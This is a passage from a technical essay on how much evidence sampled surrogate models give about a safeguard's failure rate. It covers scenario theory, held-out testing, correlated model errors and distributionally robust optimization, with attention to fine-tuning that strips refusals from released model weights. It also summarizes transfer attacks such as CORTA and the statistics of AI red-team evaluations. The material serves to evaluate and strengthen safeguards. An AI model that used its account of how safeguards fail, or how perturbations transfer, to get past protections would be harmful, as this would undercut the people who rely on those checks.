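The number of dials matters only because it limits how many surrogates can determine the solution. Scenario theory calls these surrogates support constraints, because removing any one of them changes the solution. *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) notes that the proofs use convexity only to cap the number of support constraints at *d*. If another argument gives a smaller cap, that cap can replace *d*, even without convexity, as long as the support constraints alone reproduce the solution.

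*Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) describes proving a useful cap for non-convex problems as almost impossible. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) instead tune first, then calculate the guarantee from the number of samples needed to reproduce the solution they obtained. Garatti and Campi (2023) showed that the main results of this "wait-and-judge" approach hold without convexity.

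The most general version is in Campi and Garatti (2023), in *Compression, Generalization and Learning*. A compression rule selects *k* of the *N* surrogates that would produce the same safeguard on their own. The rule must satisfy a condition called preference: if it passes over a subset once, it cannot select that subset after someone adds another surrogate. The theorem bounds the chance that a new surrogate would change the selection, which any surrogate that defeats the safeguard must do. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most the α between *k*/*N* and 1 that solves

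$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j=k}^{N-1}\frac{\binom{j}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}(1-\alpha)^{-(N-j)}=1.$$

The bound does not depend on how many numbers the defender adjusted. If 20 out of 1,000 surrogates determine the safeguard and β is one in a million, the bound is 5.5 percent for ten adjusted numbers or 150,528. As *N* grows, the bound approaches *k*/*N*. The bound is weak for small samples. If three out of ten surrogates determine the safeguard, it is 71 percent at 95 percent confidence.

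The usual ways of tuning a safeguard make *k* large. When a defender minimizes average harm, dropping any surrogate usually changes the solution slightly. Then *k* equals *N* and there is no guarantee. Minimizing worst-case harm can make *k* much smaller, but with gradient descent a surrogate may count toward *k* only because it influenced the early steps.

For algorithms that lack compression, Campi and Garatti mention using an "importance procedure" to select examples. One such procedure is almost the loop that robust optimizers use to search for a worst case, with the defender retuning from scratch after adding each surrogate to a list. It stops once the safeguard holds against every surrogate not on the list. *k* is the number of surrogates on the list, so a shorter list gives a better bound.

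The smallest set of surrogates that reproduces a solution can be very hard to find, according to *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026). In a convex problem, one can usually look for it among the surrogates for which harm is exactly at the limit *t*. In a non-convex problem, a surrogate may have ruled out a group of safeguards with better objective values, even though its harm under the chosen safeguard is well below the limit. Any set that reproduces the solution still gives a valid bound, but the bound is weaker if the set is larger than necessary. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox for convex problems, relies on this when its count exceeds the true minimum.

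Another way to avoid the dependence on *d* is to require the safeguard to beat each surrogate by a margin. Lauer (2023), in *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension*, shows that for one class of problems the required sample size then doesn't depend explicitly on the number of variables.

### When no sample is large enough

Some methods of choosing a safeguard never become reliable, however many surrogates the defender draws. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, ask which methods do become reliable. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that for every ε and β, the same sample size is large enough for every distribution *P*.

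One example is a path between two points that must avoid a barrier placed at a random angle. The shortest parabola that avoids all the sampled barriers is PAC, because a single barrier touching it is enough to determine it. If the path can take any shape, the shortest one is not PAC, because it can bend closely around each sampled barrier, so it may hit barriers at other angles.

A safeguard can stop every surrogate it was tuned against and fail against every other model. For example, a defender could build a perturbation from small patches, adding one for each surrogate, with each patch stopping only that model. If the population consists of 2*N* equally common models, *N* draws cover at most half of them, so the violation probability is at least one half. Increasing *N* doesn't help if the population can always be larger. Berger and Jungers define the dVC dimension as the size of the largest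 set of cases on which a method satisfies exactly the cases it has seen and fails all the others. They prove that a method with infinite dVC dimension is not probably approximately correct (PAC).

However, a finite dVC dimension does not prove that a method works. Known sufficient conditions include a compression of bounded size and a finite VC dimension, but some methods work without meeting them. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the available decisions can split into satisfied and violated in every possible way. No known condition determines, for every method, whether it works.

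### Testing on fresh models

The defender can avoid most of this theory by setting some models aside. Once the safeguard is fixed, each independent held-out model defeats it with probability *V*(*x*). If *V*(*x*) is ε, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − ε)^*n*, the same formula as for a safeguard with one dial. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound with 95 percent confidence:

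$$\varepsilon = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a safeguard has no failures in 30 tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 9.5 percent. One failure in 30 would raise the bound to 14.9 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent takes 299 tests with no failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same arithmetic for harmful prompts, with the rule of thumb that the bound is about 3/*n* after *n* tests with no failures.

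The test works for any safeguard, convex or not, with any number of adjustable parameters. To show with 99.9999 percent confidence that the violation probability is at most 10 percent, a defender must test the safeguard on 132 fresh models without a failure. Getting the same guarantee from tuning alone required 477 surrogates for ten parameters and three million for the image. Testing only measures a safeguard, so the defender still needs surrogates to find a good one.

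Most published tests are far smaller. *Unlearnable Faces* used only three architectures other than the surrogate's own. Even if these had been drawn at random from the models scrapers use, three successes would only put an upper bound of 63 percent on the failure rate.

Using the same held-out models to choose between safeguards weakens the test. Suppose a defender tests 20 safeguards on the same 30 models and deploys one that passed every test. To account for the chance that a bad safeguard passed by luck, the defender can divide the permitted 5 percent error by 20, which raises the upper bound on the safeguard's failure rate from 9.5 to 18 percent.

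### Thirty models can be fewer than thirty tests

If the 30 models come from six families of five and the members of each family behave alike, the defender has effectively run six tests, and the bound is 39 percent.

When family members are only partly alike, survey statisticians divide the sample size by a "design effect" of 1 + (*s* − 1)ρ, where *s* is the family size and ρ is the correlation between two members' results. With ρ = 0.5, the 30 models count as 10. Kaur warns against using this effective sample size in the exact formula, which assumes independent trials. The formula would give 26 percent here, whereas a beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly, gives 20 percent.

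If the adversary uses a model from one of the six families, tests on other models in that family are highly informative. But it is a mistake to count five models from the same family as five separate pieces of evidence about a seventh family.

The closest recent measurements of how similar real models are cover whether they get the same questions wrong, not whether the same safeguard fails against them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of models is equivalent to more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones.

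Models that process images, which matter more for protected photographs, show a similar pattern. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 vision-language models from eight families were equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, so even unrelated developers' models had much in common. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean error correlation of 0.77 among three leading companies' models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among people.

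The correlation may rise as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models with the same developer or base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. If two models err with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability

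$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For two models that each err 20 percent of the time, lowering the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs of language models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. They read each model's judgment of false claims from its internal activations. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in cross-family pairs. With a second way of reading the activations, the share was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent within them.

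Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all cases, and the failures of any two are independent. If the number of failures per case is always even, all three never fail at once. If it is always odd, they all fail on a quarter of cases. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point in general and gives evidence that it matters in practice. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A defender who estimates the chance of a shared blind spot from pairwise correlations could therefore easily underestimate it.

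### The part that more surrogates cannot reduce

Even an independent sample is informative only about the population it came from. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tuning on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, when the target is a vision transformer. It derives a bound that separates the error due to a small sample from the error due to sampling the wrong population. The bound concerns adversarial examples, so the "attacker" in the paper corresponds to the person protecting a picture.

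Let *R*ₛ(*x*) be the perturbation's expected loss over the surrogate population, and *R*ₜ(*x*) its expected loss over the target population. A high loss means that the perturbation tends to fail. The derivation starts from an identity:

$$R_T(x)=\big[R_T(x)-R_S(x)\big]+R_S(x).$$

Zheng and colleagues bound *R*ₛ with a PAC-Bayesian argument, which treats the perturbation as something learned from *N* sampled models. They allow for small random changes to the perturbation, and so the bound uses the worst average loss on the sampled surrogates anywhere within a distance ρ of it. A perturbation at a "flat" minimum, where nearby perturbations work almost as well, therefore gets a better bound. To this they add a sampling term, whose main part is

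$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac d2\,\log\!\Big(1+\frac{\gamma^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log N}{d}}\,\big)^2\Big)+\log\frac N\beta}{2(N-1)}},$$

where γ is the limit on the size of the perturbation and *d* is again the number of pixel values.

The sampling term shrinks as *N* grows, but it increases with *d*. For the 224 by 224 image with ρ = γ, it takes about 26,000 surrogates to bring the term below 1, and a bound above 1 is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 2.6 million, close to the three million from the scenario formula. With the handful of surrogates people use in practice, the inequality gives no useful guarantee, though it gives a reason to look for flat minima. Zheng and colleagues built an attack that looks for flat minima and uses a varied set of surrogates, and it achieved higher success rates than 23 existing attacks.

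The bracketed difference in the identity is the gap between the populations. For a loss between 0 and 1, the simplest version of the bound on it is

$$R_T(x)-R_S(x)\;\le\;\sup_{x'}\big|R_T(x')-R_S(x')\big|,$$

where *x*′ ranges over all permitted perturbations that work well enough on the surrogate population. *N* does not appear. Suppose a perturbation fails against 2 percent of convolutional networks and 60 percent of transformers, and scrapers use the two equally often. It then fails against 31 percent of scrapers' models. A defender who samples only convolutional networks can estimate the 2 percent ever more precisely, but the gap of 29 points stays. Zheng and colleagues do not estimate this gap from data, since the target models are unavailable, and use it only as a guide to choosing surrogates.

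## What does distributionally robust optimization add?

A defender who expects the real population of adversaries to differ from the sampled one can guard against many populations at once. Distributionally robust optimization does this by taking the worst average harm over an ambiguity set 𝒫. Write μ for a distribution in the set, since P already names a safeguard. The robust value of a safeguard *x* is then

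$$V(x)=\sup_{\mu\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mu}[h(x,m)].$$

If the true distribution μ\* belongs to 𝒫, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mu^*}[h(x,m)]\;\le\;V(x),$$

because the supremum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, describe two ways to get the set wrong. If it is too small, it may leave out μ\*, and the inequality can fail. If it is very large, the inequality holds but the bound may lie far above the true harm.

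The perturbation that fails against 2 percent of convolutional networks and 60 percent of transformers has a robust value of 31 percent if 𝒫 contains every mixture of the two populations with at most half transformers. The defender no longer has to know the exact share of transformers. But the calculation uses the 60 percent figure, which a defender who has tested only convolutional networks does not have.

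### A bound on the average

The guarantee limits average harm across a population, but a single model can do much more harm than the average. Harm is never negative, so by Markov's inequality the share of models that do harm of *t* or more is at most *V*/*t*, where *V* is the robust value. If *V* is 20, up to 40 percent of adversaries could do harm of 50 or more. This bound is sharp, because the average is exactly 20 when 40 percent of models do harm of 50 and the rest do none. Kuhn and colleagues point out that Markov's inequality solves a distributionally robust problem in which only the mean is known.

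Averaging over models makes sense for someone whose photographs many scrapers will collect. It makes less sense for a developer releasing weights, who needs a worst case over models because a single fine-tuner who restores the model's knowledge of weapons can share the result with everyone else.

### Sets defined by known averages

The oldest ambiguity sets, called moment sets, contain every distribution with certain averages. In 1958, Herbert Scarf studied how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. In general, a moment set contains every distribution for which the average of some features *f(m)* lies in a given set *F*. A defender could let *f(m)* be 1 for transformers and 0 for other networks, so its average is the share of transformers.

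Computing the robust value directly means searching over infinitely many distributions. Duality replaces this search with a minimization over a few numbers. For a moment set, Kuhn and colleagues prove that

$$V(x)\;\le\;\inf_{\lambda_0,\lambda}\;\lambda_0+\sup_{u\in F}\lambda\cdot u\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lambda_0+\lambda\cdot f(m)\ge h(x,m)\ \text{for every }m,$$

with equality under mild conditions. The constraint puts a linear function of the features above the harm from every model. The average of that function depends only on the averages of the features, which the defender knows, and it cannot be lower than the average harm.

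In the invented table, safeguard P allows harm of 5 from models A and B and 50 from C. Suppose A and B are convolutional networks, C is a transformer, and at most 20 percent of adversaries use transformers. P's harm for all three models is 5 + 45*f(m)*, where *f(m)* is 1 for a transformer and 0 for a convolutional network, so its robust value is 5 + 45 × 0.2 = 14. Q allows harm of 30 from every model, so P is the better choice even though its worst case is 50.

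A moment set can include models the defender has never seen. If D is also a transformer and does harm of 70 under P, the function becomes 5 + 65*f(m)* and the robust value rises to 18. But the constraint must hold for every possible model, so the defender still needs an upper limit on the harm from each, as with an uncertainty set. Moment sets also tend to include implausible populations, because very different distributions can share the same averages.

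### Reweighting the surrogates

Most recent work starts instead from a reference distribution μ₀, usually equal weights on the surrogates, and includes every distribution within a radius *r* of it. One way to measure how far apart two distributions are is an *f*-divergence:

$$D(\mu,\mu_0)=\sum_i \mu_{0,i}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu_i}{\mu_{0,i}}\right),$$

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The sum compares the share of each model in the two populations. If the ball contains only reweightings of the surrogates, its robust value is

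$$V(x)=\inf_{\lambda_0,\;\lambda>0}\;\lambda_0+\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\!\left[\lambda\,\varphi^*\!\left(\frac{h(x,m)-\lambda_0}{\lambda}\right)\right],\qquad \varphi^*(t)=\sup_{s\ge0}\,\{ts-\varphi(s)\}.$$

This leaves two numbers to find, however many surrogates there are. λ sets the penalty on divergence, and a shift towards more harmful models has to add enough harm to offset that penalty.

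For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, φ(*s*) = *s* ln *s* − *s* + 1, and the formula reduces to

$$V(x)=\inf_{\lambda>0}\;\lambda r+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}\big[e^{h(x,m)/\lambda}\big].$$

In the worst-case population, each surrogate's weight is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the harm it causes. For safeguard P, a KL radius of 0.1 allows model C's share to rise from 33 to 55 percent, which raises average harm from 20 to 29.8.

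The chi-squared divergence uses φ(*s*) = (*s* − 1)². For a small enough radius,

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[h(x,m)]+\sqrt{r\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mu_0}[h(x,m)]}.$$

Uneven harm across the models therefore raises the robust value. P's harms of 5, 5 and 50 have a standard deviation of 21.2, so its robust value is 20 + 21.2√*r*. Q's harm is 30 against all three models, so its robust value stays at 30.

Total variation, with φ(*s*) = ½|*s* − 1|, is the easiest to interpret. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. If a share *r* of adversaries comes from another population, the resulting mixture is within a distance *r* of the reference distribution. A defender who thinks nine in ten scrapers use models like the surrogates could therefore set *r* to 0.1.

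### Total variation on the invented table

The starting population weights A, B and C equally, and only reweightings of these three are allowed. At radius *r*, the worst reweighting moves a share *r* of the total weight from the least harmful model to the most harmful one. For P, that means moving weight from A or B, where harm is 5, to C, where it is 50, so the worst average is 20 + 45*r*. For Q, it stays at 30. The earlier coin toss between P and S has expected harms of 27.5, 12.5 and 27.5 for A, B and C, so its worst average is 22.5 + 15*r* for radii up to 1/3.

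| Radius | P | Q | Coin toss between P and S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 22.5 |
| 1/12 | 23.75 | 30 | 23.75 |
| 1/6 | 27.5 | 30 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 35 | 30 | 27.5 |

Among all mixtures of the three safeguards, P is best below a radius of 1/12 and the coin toss is best above it. At a radius of 1/6, for example, the ball contains a population with 7/18 A, 3/18 B and 8/18 C. P and S both average 25 against this population and Q averages 30, so every mixture averages at least 25 against it, and the coin toss achieves 25. Wang and Wang note that, under mild conditions, optimizing against a single distribution of this kind gives the same optimal value as optimizing against the whole ambiguity set.

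At a radius of 1/3, the coin toss reaches 27.5, its worst case over A, B and C. Increasing the radius therefore moves the defender gradually from the plain average to the worst case, and the defender has to use evidence to decide where to stop. A developer who releases weights cannot benefit from the coin toss and should switch from P to Q at a radius of 2/9.

### A model with no weight in the reference

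None of these figures involves model D. For a KL or chi-squared ball centred on the surrogates, this is unavoidable. Suppose a distribution gives D a share ε > 0, while the reference gives it zero. Then D adds

$$\varepsilon\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{0}=\infty\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{(\varepsilon-0)^2}{0}=\infty$$

to the divergence. No finite radius admits such a distribution, however small ε is. A larger radius only permits more extreme reweightings of A, B and C. With three equally weighted surrogates, a KL ball already contains every reweighting once its radius reaches ln 3, or about 1.1. P's robust value then stops at 50, although D does harm of 70.

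The limit depends on the reference distribution as well as the divergence. If a developer spreads the reference over a continuous range of learning rates, the KL ball includes populations concentrated on rates nobody sampled. But it still excludes any population that uses an optimizer or dataset to which the reference gives no weight.

Zheng and colleagues run into the same limit when they bound the gap between surrogate and target populations. They assume that one function with a common set of parameters can represent every architecture, so that all the distributions have densities on the same space. Their KL bound compares only the losses of perturbations that work well on the surrogates, not the full distributions. It still becomes infinite if such a perturbation has a higher average loss on the targets than on any model in the surrogate population.

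Total variation can admit unseen models if the defender doesn't restrict the ball to reweightings. A ball of radius *r* then contains distributions that give a share *r* to D. P's worst average becomes 20 + 65*r* and Q's becomes 30 + 5*r*, so Q is better above a radius of 1/6, and the coin toss is never the best choice. For this calculation, the defender must know how much harm D does and that no other model does more. If the defender knows only that harm cannot exceed 100, the worst averages are 20 + 95*r* for P and 30 + 70*r* for Q. P is then the best choice for every radius up to 1/3, although it does worst against the actual D.

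Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence also allows unseen models. If the new population gives D a 10 percent share and scales the surrogates down equally, the reversed divergence is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. But an *f*-divergence depends only on probabilities, not on how similar the models are. Giving the same share to a slightly retrained copy of A or to a wholly new architecture produces the same divergence, so the worst distribution always puts its spare weight on the most harmful model the defender considers possible.

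### When a safeguard either works or fails

Defenders may care only whether a safeguard fails, as when any recovery of dangerous knowledge counts as a failure. Let harm be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that average harm is the failure rate. The robust value then bounds the failure rate for every population in the set. But if the set is an *f*-divergence ball of reweightings, the robust value ranks safeguards exactly as *v*, their failure rate on the reference population, does.

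1. Reweighting the models changes the failure rate from *v* to some *w*. The cheapest way to do so multiplies the weight of every model that defeats the safeguard by *w*/*v*, and the weight of every other model by (1 − *w*)/(1 − *v*). Because φ is convex, uneven factors within either group can only add divergence.
2. The divergence is then *v* φ(*w*/*v*) + (1 − *v*) φ((1 − *w*)/(1 − *v*)). It depends on the safeguard only through *v*, so the worst failure rate is the same function *g*(*v*) for every safeguard.
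3. This function increases with *v* until it reaches 1. Take the worst population for a given *v*, with failure rate *w* below 1, and relabel each success as a failure with probability *q*. The reference rate rises to *v* + *q*(1 − *v*) and the worst population's rate to *w* + *q*(1 − *w*). Relabelling both populations by the same rule cannot increase the divergence between them, so a safeguard with the higher reference rate also has a higher worst rate.

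With a chi-squared radius of 0.1, for example, failure rates of 10 and 20 percent become worst-case rates of about 19 and 33 percent. Both rates rise, but their order stays the same. If *g* reaches 1 for several safeguards, their robust values are the same and cannot be used to rank them.

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved the corresponding result for classifiers, with data points in place of adversary models and misclassification in place of failure. They found it surprising because people use the method to prepare classifiers for shifted data.

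Tuning on a smooth measure, such as a face recognizer's loss, can change which safeguard the defender finds, because the worst population gives more weight to models with higher losses. Hu and colleagues show that, for classifiers, the result is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. A steeper loss makes the solution more sensitive to outliers, so one unusual surrogate may strongly influence it, and the safeguard is not guaranteed to fail less often when the population shifts.

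The ball increases the evidence the defender needs, though it does not change the choice between safeguards. Kuhn and colleagues report that requiring a low failure probability across such a ball is equivalent to requiring a lower one under the reference distribution. To keep the failure rate below 10 percent throughout a chi-squared ball of radius 0.1, the rate on the reference population must be at most 3.9 percent. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 76 held-out models without a failure, compared with 29 if the limit on the reference population were 10 percent.

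Hu and colleagues avoid their result by adding assumptions about the structure of the shift. A defender could, for example, let the shares of whole model families change but keep the mix within each family fixed. Suppose there are two families of equal size. One safeguard fails against 10 percent of each, and another fails against none of the first family and 16 percent of the second. The second safeguard has the lower average failure rate, 8 percent. But if either family's share can rise to 80 percent, the second safeguard's failure rate can reach 12.8 percent, while the first's stays at 10. The ranking changes because weight can no longer move to the models that defeat a safeguard without also moving to the rest of their family.

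### Putting a distance between models

A Wasserstein ball also takes account of how similar models are. It requires a distance *d(m, m′)* between them. Picture the reference distribution as piles of sand sitting on the surrogates. The Wasserstein distance to another distribution is the least total work needed to move the sand into its shape, where work is the amount moved times the distance:

$$W(\mu,\mu_0)=\inf_{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(m,m')\sim\gamma}\,[d(m,m')].$$

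Each γ is a plan for moving the sand, formally a joint distribution with marginals μ and μ₀. Moving a small share of weight to an unseen model adds a finite amount to the Wasserstein distance, so a ball of positive radius includes some populations that contain that model. If D is at distance 4 from every surrogate, a ball of radius 0.1 allows D a share of at most 2.5 percent. A close copy of a surrogate could have a much larger share. If all distances between different models equal 1, the Wasserstein distance is the total variation distance.

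The robust value again has a dual form, which Kuhn and colleagues derive:

$$V(x)=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\;\lambda r+\mathbb{E}_{m'\sim\mu_0}\Big[\sup_m\big\{h(x,m)-\lambda\,d(m,m')\big\}\Big].$$

For each surrogate *m′*, the inner supremum is the largest value, over all models, of harm minus a penalty for distance from *m′*. The defender still has to search over models, but no longer over distributions.

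If harm changes smoothly between models, with Lipschitz constant *L*, the search becomes unnecessary. With λ = *L*, the charge for leaving a surrogate always cancels any gain in harm, and so

$$V(x)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_0}[h(x,m)]+L\,r.$$

Suppose the three surrogates are 1 apart and *L* is 45 for safeguard P. With a radius of 0.1, average harm is at most 20 + 4.5 = 24.5, even for populations that include D. The formula resembles the earlier bound for models just outside an uncertainty set, but uses an average instead of the maximum. It is just as hard to apply to neural networks.

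Without smoothness, a small ball can give a very high robust value. Suppose a safeguard stops every surrogate, but the nearest model that defeats the safeguard is at distance 0.1 from each one. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 lets half the population move to such models, so the worst failure rate is 50 percent. If the distance is 1 instead, the worst rate is 5 percent. A Wasserstein ball can therefore distinguish two safeguards with identical failure rates on the surrogates, while an *f*-divergence ball cannot because it only reweights the surrogates. But the defender has to find the nearest models that defeat each safeguard, and an incomplete search may make a safeguard look better than it is.

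Statistical theory for Wasserstein balls covers both sampling error and a limited shift in the population. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, prove that the robust value computed from *n* independent samples bounds the true average with high probability, provided that the radius is at least of order 1/√*n* and not too large. Earlier general results needed a radius of order *n*^(−1/*d*), where *d* is the number of dimensions. When *d* is large, that radius shrinks very slowly as *n* grows. With extra radius, the bound also holds for populations near the one that produced the samples.

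Their theorem assumes that the possible cases form a bounded convex set and that the loss varies smoothly across it. Fine-tuning runs that differ only in learning rate and weight decay might meet these conditions, but a list of architectures does not, because it contains nothing halfway between a convolutional network and a transformer.

### CORTA

*Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to transferable perturbations. Its method, CORTA, changes an image so that classifiers mislabel it. The paper formalizes transfer as a distributionally robust problem over plausible target models, which it represents by disturbing a single surrogate in two ways.

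Changes to the surrogate's weights stand for targets that draw the boundaries between classes differently. Searching over all such changes would be expensive, so Li and colleagues penalize the sensitivity of the surrogate's outputs to its weights. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If independent random changes δ to the weights have mean zero and variance σ², then to first order the outputs change by *J*δ, and

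$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2=\sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2,$$

where ‖*J*‖²\_F is the sum of the squared entries of *J*. Penalizing this sum favours perturbations whose effect survives small changes in the weights. It plays much the same role as the term *L r* in the Wasserstein bound.

CORTA also disturbs the surrogate's internal representations by randomly blending the activations from the altered picture with those from the original. It looks for a perturbation that still works on average. This imitates a target whose features respond only partly to the perturbation.

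On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, two standard image datasets, CORTA outperformed earlier transfer methods, including some that used several surrogates, against both convolutional networks and transformers. When Li and colleagues tuned on a ResNet-18 and tested on Swin-B, a transformer, CORTA beat the best earlier method by 19.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that a well-chosen neighbourhood of one model can be more useful than several surrogates.

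The theoretical guarantee covers less than the experiments. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that connects their approximations to the robust objective, which concerns disturbed versions of the surrogate. Changing a ResNet-18's weights cannot turn it into Swin-B, so applying the guarantee to Swin-B requires assuming that a transformer responds to the perturbation like some disturbed ResNet-18. The experiments support this assumption for the models tested but do not prove it for others. CORTA, like the game of Bose and colleagues, perturbs inputs to an already trained classifier, so its results do not carry over directly to face cloaks.

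## How should the ambiguity set be chosen?

According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), the ambiguity set should usually be as small as possible while still containing the true distribution, at least with high confidence. If the set is built around surrogates, its radius has to allow both for an unlucky sample of surrogates and for adversaries who come from a different population. Adding more surrogates cannot correct for that difference in population.

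### One radius, two jobs

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give each job its own term. Their result applies to any score measured on independent samples, so the score can be harm. Suppose a defender has finished tuning a safeguard and measures the harm from *K* held-out models. To get a level of harm that at most a share δ of adversaries will exceed, the defender can use

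$$\mathrm{Quantile}_{1-\delta}(h_1,\dots,h_K)\;+\;r_K(\beta)\;+\;\eta.$$

Here *r*ₖ(β) covers sampling error with confidence 1 − β, and η covers the shift. Using η assumes that one can pair the sampled population with the adversaries so that harm differs by at most η within each pair.

The sampling term is

$$r_K(\beta)=\frac1c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2K}},$$

where *c* is a lower bound on the probability density of harm across its whole range. If harm is spread evenly from 0 to 100, *c* is 0.01. At 95 percent confidence the term is then 24.8 points for 30 models, 7.8 for 300 and 2.5 for 3,000. If the shift can add 10 points, η is 10 in all three cases.

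An even spread is the best case for a given range. A safeguard that stops most models but fails badly against a few has a low density between those two outcomes, which makes the radius very large. The defender also usually doesn't know *c*. In practice people tune the radius, and Long and colleagues point out that the guarantee for the true distribution then no longer follows.

A finished safeguard doesn't need this radius to cover sampling error. Conformal prediction, the other method in the paper, works for any distribution and uses a higher-ranked value among the measured harms instead of adding a margin. With 29 held-out models, the defender can use the largest measured harm and have 95 percent confidence that at most 10 percent of the population they were sampled from would do more harm. The defender then adds η to account for the shift.

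Optimizing over a Wasserstein ball still requires choosing a radius. The older radius, of order *n*^(−1/*d*), makes the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. For a fine-tuner with five free settings (*d* = 5), halving this radius takes 32 times as many runs. But the defender only needs the robust value to be at least as high as the true average harm. Azizian and colleagues analyse the robust value directly, so they get a radius of order 1/√*n*. Earlier work by Gao also avoided the dependence on dimension, but its bounds contain error terms that vanish only as the radius goes to zero, and a radius near zero cannot cover a distribution shift.

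Azizian and colleagues do leave room. If ρₙ is the part needed for sampling error and ρ is the chosen radius, the robust value covers every population within a distance of

$$\sqrt{\rho\,(\rho-\rho_n)}$$

from the one sampled. With ρ = 0.3 and ρₙ = 0.1, that is about 0.24. The theorem also needs ρ to stay below roughly half of a "critical radius". At the critical radius, for at least one safeguard, the ball is large enough to move every model to the most harmful one. The robust value is then just the maximum harm, and the surrogates no longer affect it.

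Using the structure of the uncertain quantity can reduce the sampling term further. In *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization*, Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023) build sets that shrink faster when that quantity consists of independent parts. A developer who draws datasets, learning rates and optimizers independently could use these sets, but they don't help with the shift, because a fine-tuner may choose all three together.

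### Why surrogates can't reveal the shift

Surrogate data alone cannot determine how large η should be. A defender's adversaries might come from the same population as the surrogates, or they might all use an architecture the defender has never seen. The surrogate data would look the same in both cases, so any rule that calculates η from those data would give the same value, which would be either too small for the second case or needlessly large for the first.

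*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Heterogeneous Data Sources* (Rychener, Esteban-Pérez and colleagues, 2024) shows what kind of outside information would help. If the decision maker has a few samples from the target population, plenty from other sources, and no idea how far apart the populations are, the paper's construction reduces to a ball around the target samples and makes no use of the other data. Without target samples, a bound is possible if the decision maker has a prior belief about the distances.

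Suppose a defender thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true shift exceeds 0.3, and a 1 percent chance that sampling error exceeds 0.1. A radius of 0.4 then fails with probability at most 6 percent. More surrogates can lower the 1 percent, but the 5 percent is the defender's judgement, and if it is too low, the 6 percent bound may not hold.

### What "distance between models" could mean

Measuring η in points of harm avoids the need for a distance between models, but only for one finished safeguard. A defender who is still choosing among safeguards needs a distance that puts two models close together only if every candidate safeguard leads to similar harm from both.

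Weights are easiest to compare between copies of one released model, because the copies share an architecture and a starting point. Even then, the distance between weights is a poor measure of harm, because a few steps of fine-tuning can remove a refusal while changing the weights only slightly.

A defender can compare outputs across architectures by counting how often two models give different answers to the same inputs. The choice of inputs matters a great deal. If two trained recognizers give the same name to a protected photograph, they are both right or both wrong. The harm they do therefore differs by at most the share of protected photographs on which they disagree, which amounts to a Lipschitz constant of 1. (For face cloaks, the comparison has to use recognizers already trained on the cloaked photographs.)

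Agreement on clean pictures gives no such bound. Bose and colleagues report error rates that imply their ordinary networks agreed with the hardened one on at least three quarters of clean pictures. Perturbations still fooled the ordinary networks far more often than the hardened one, although the two results came from different generators.

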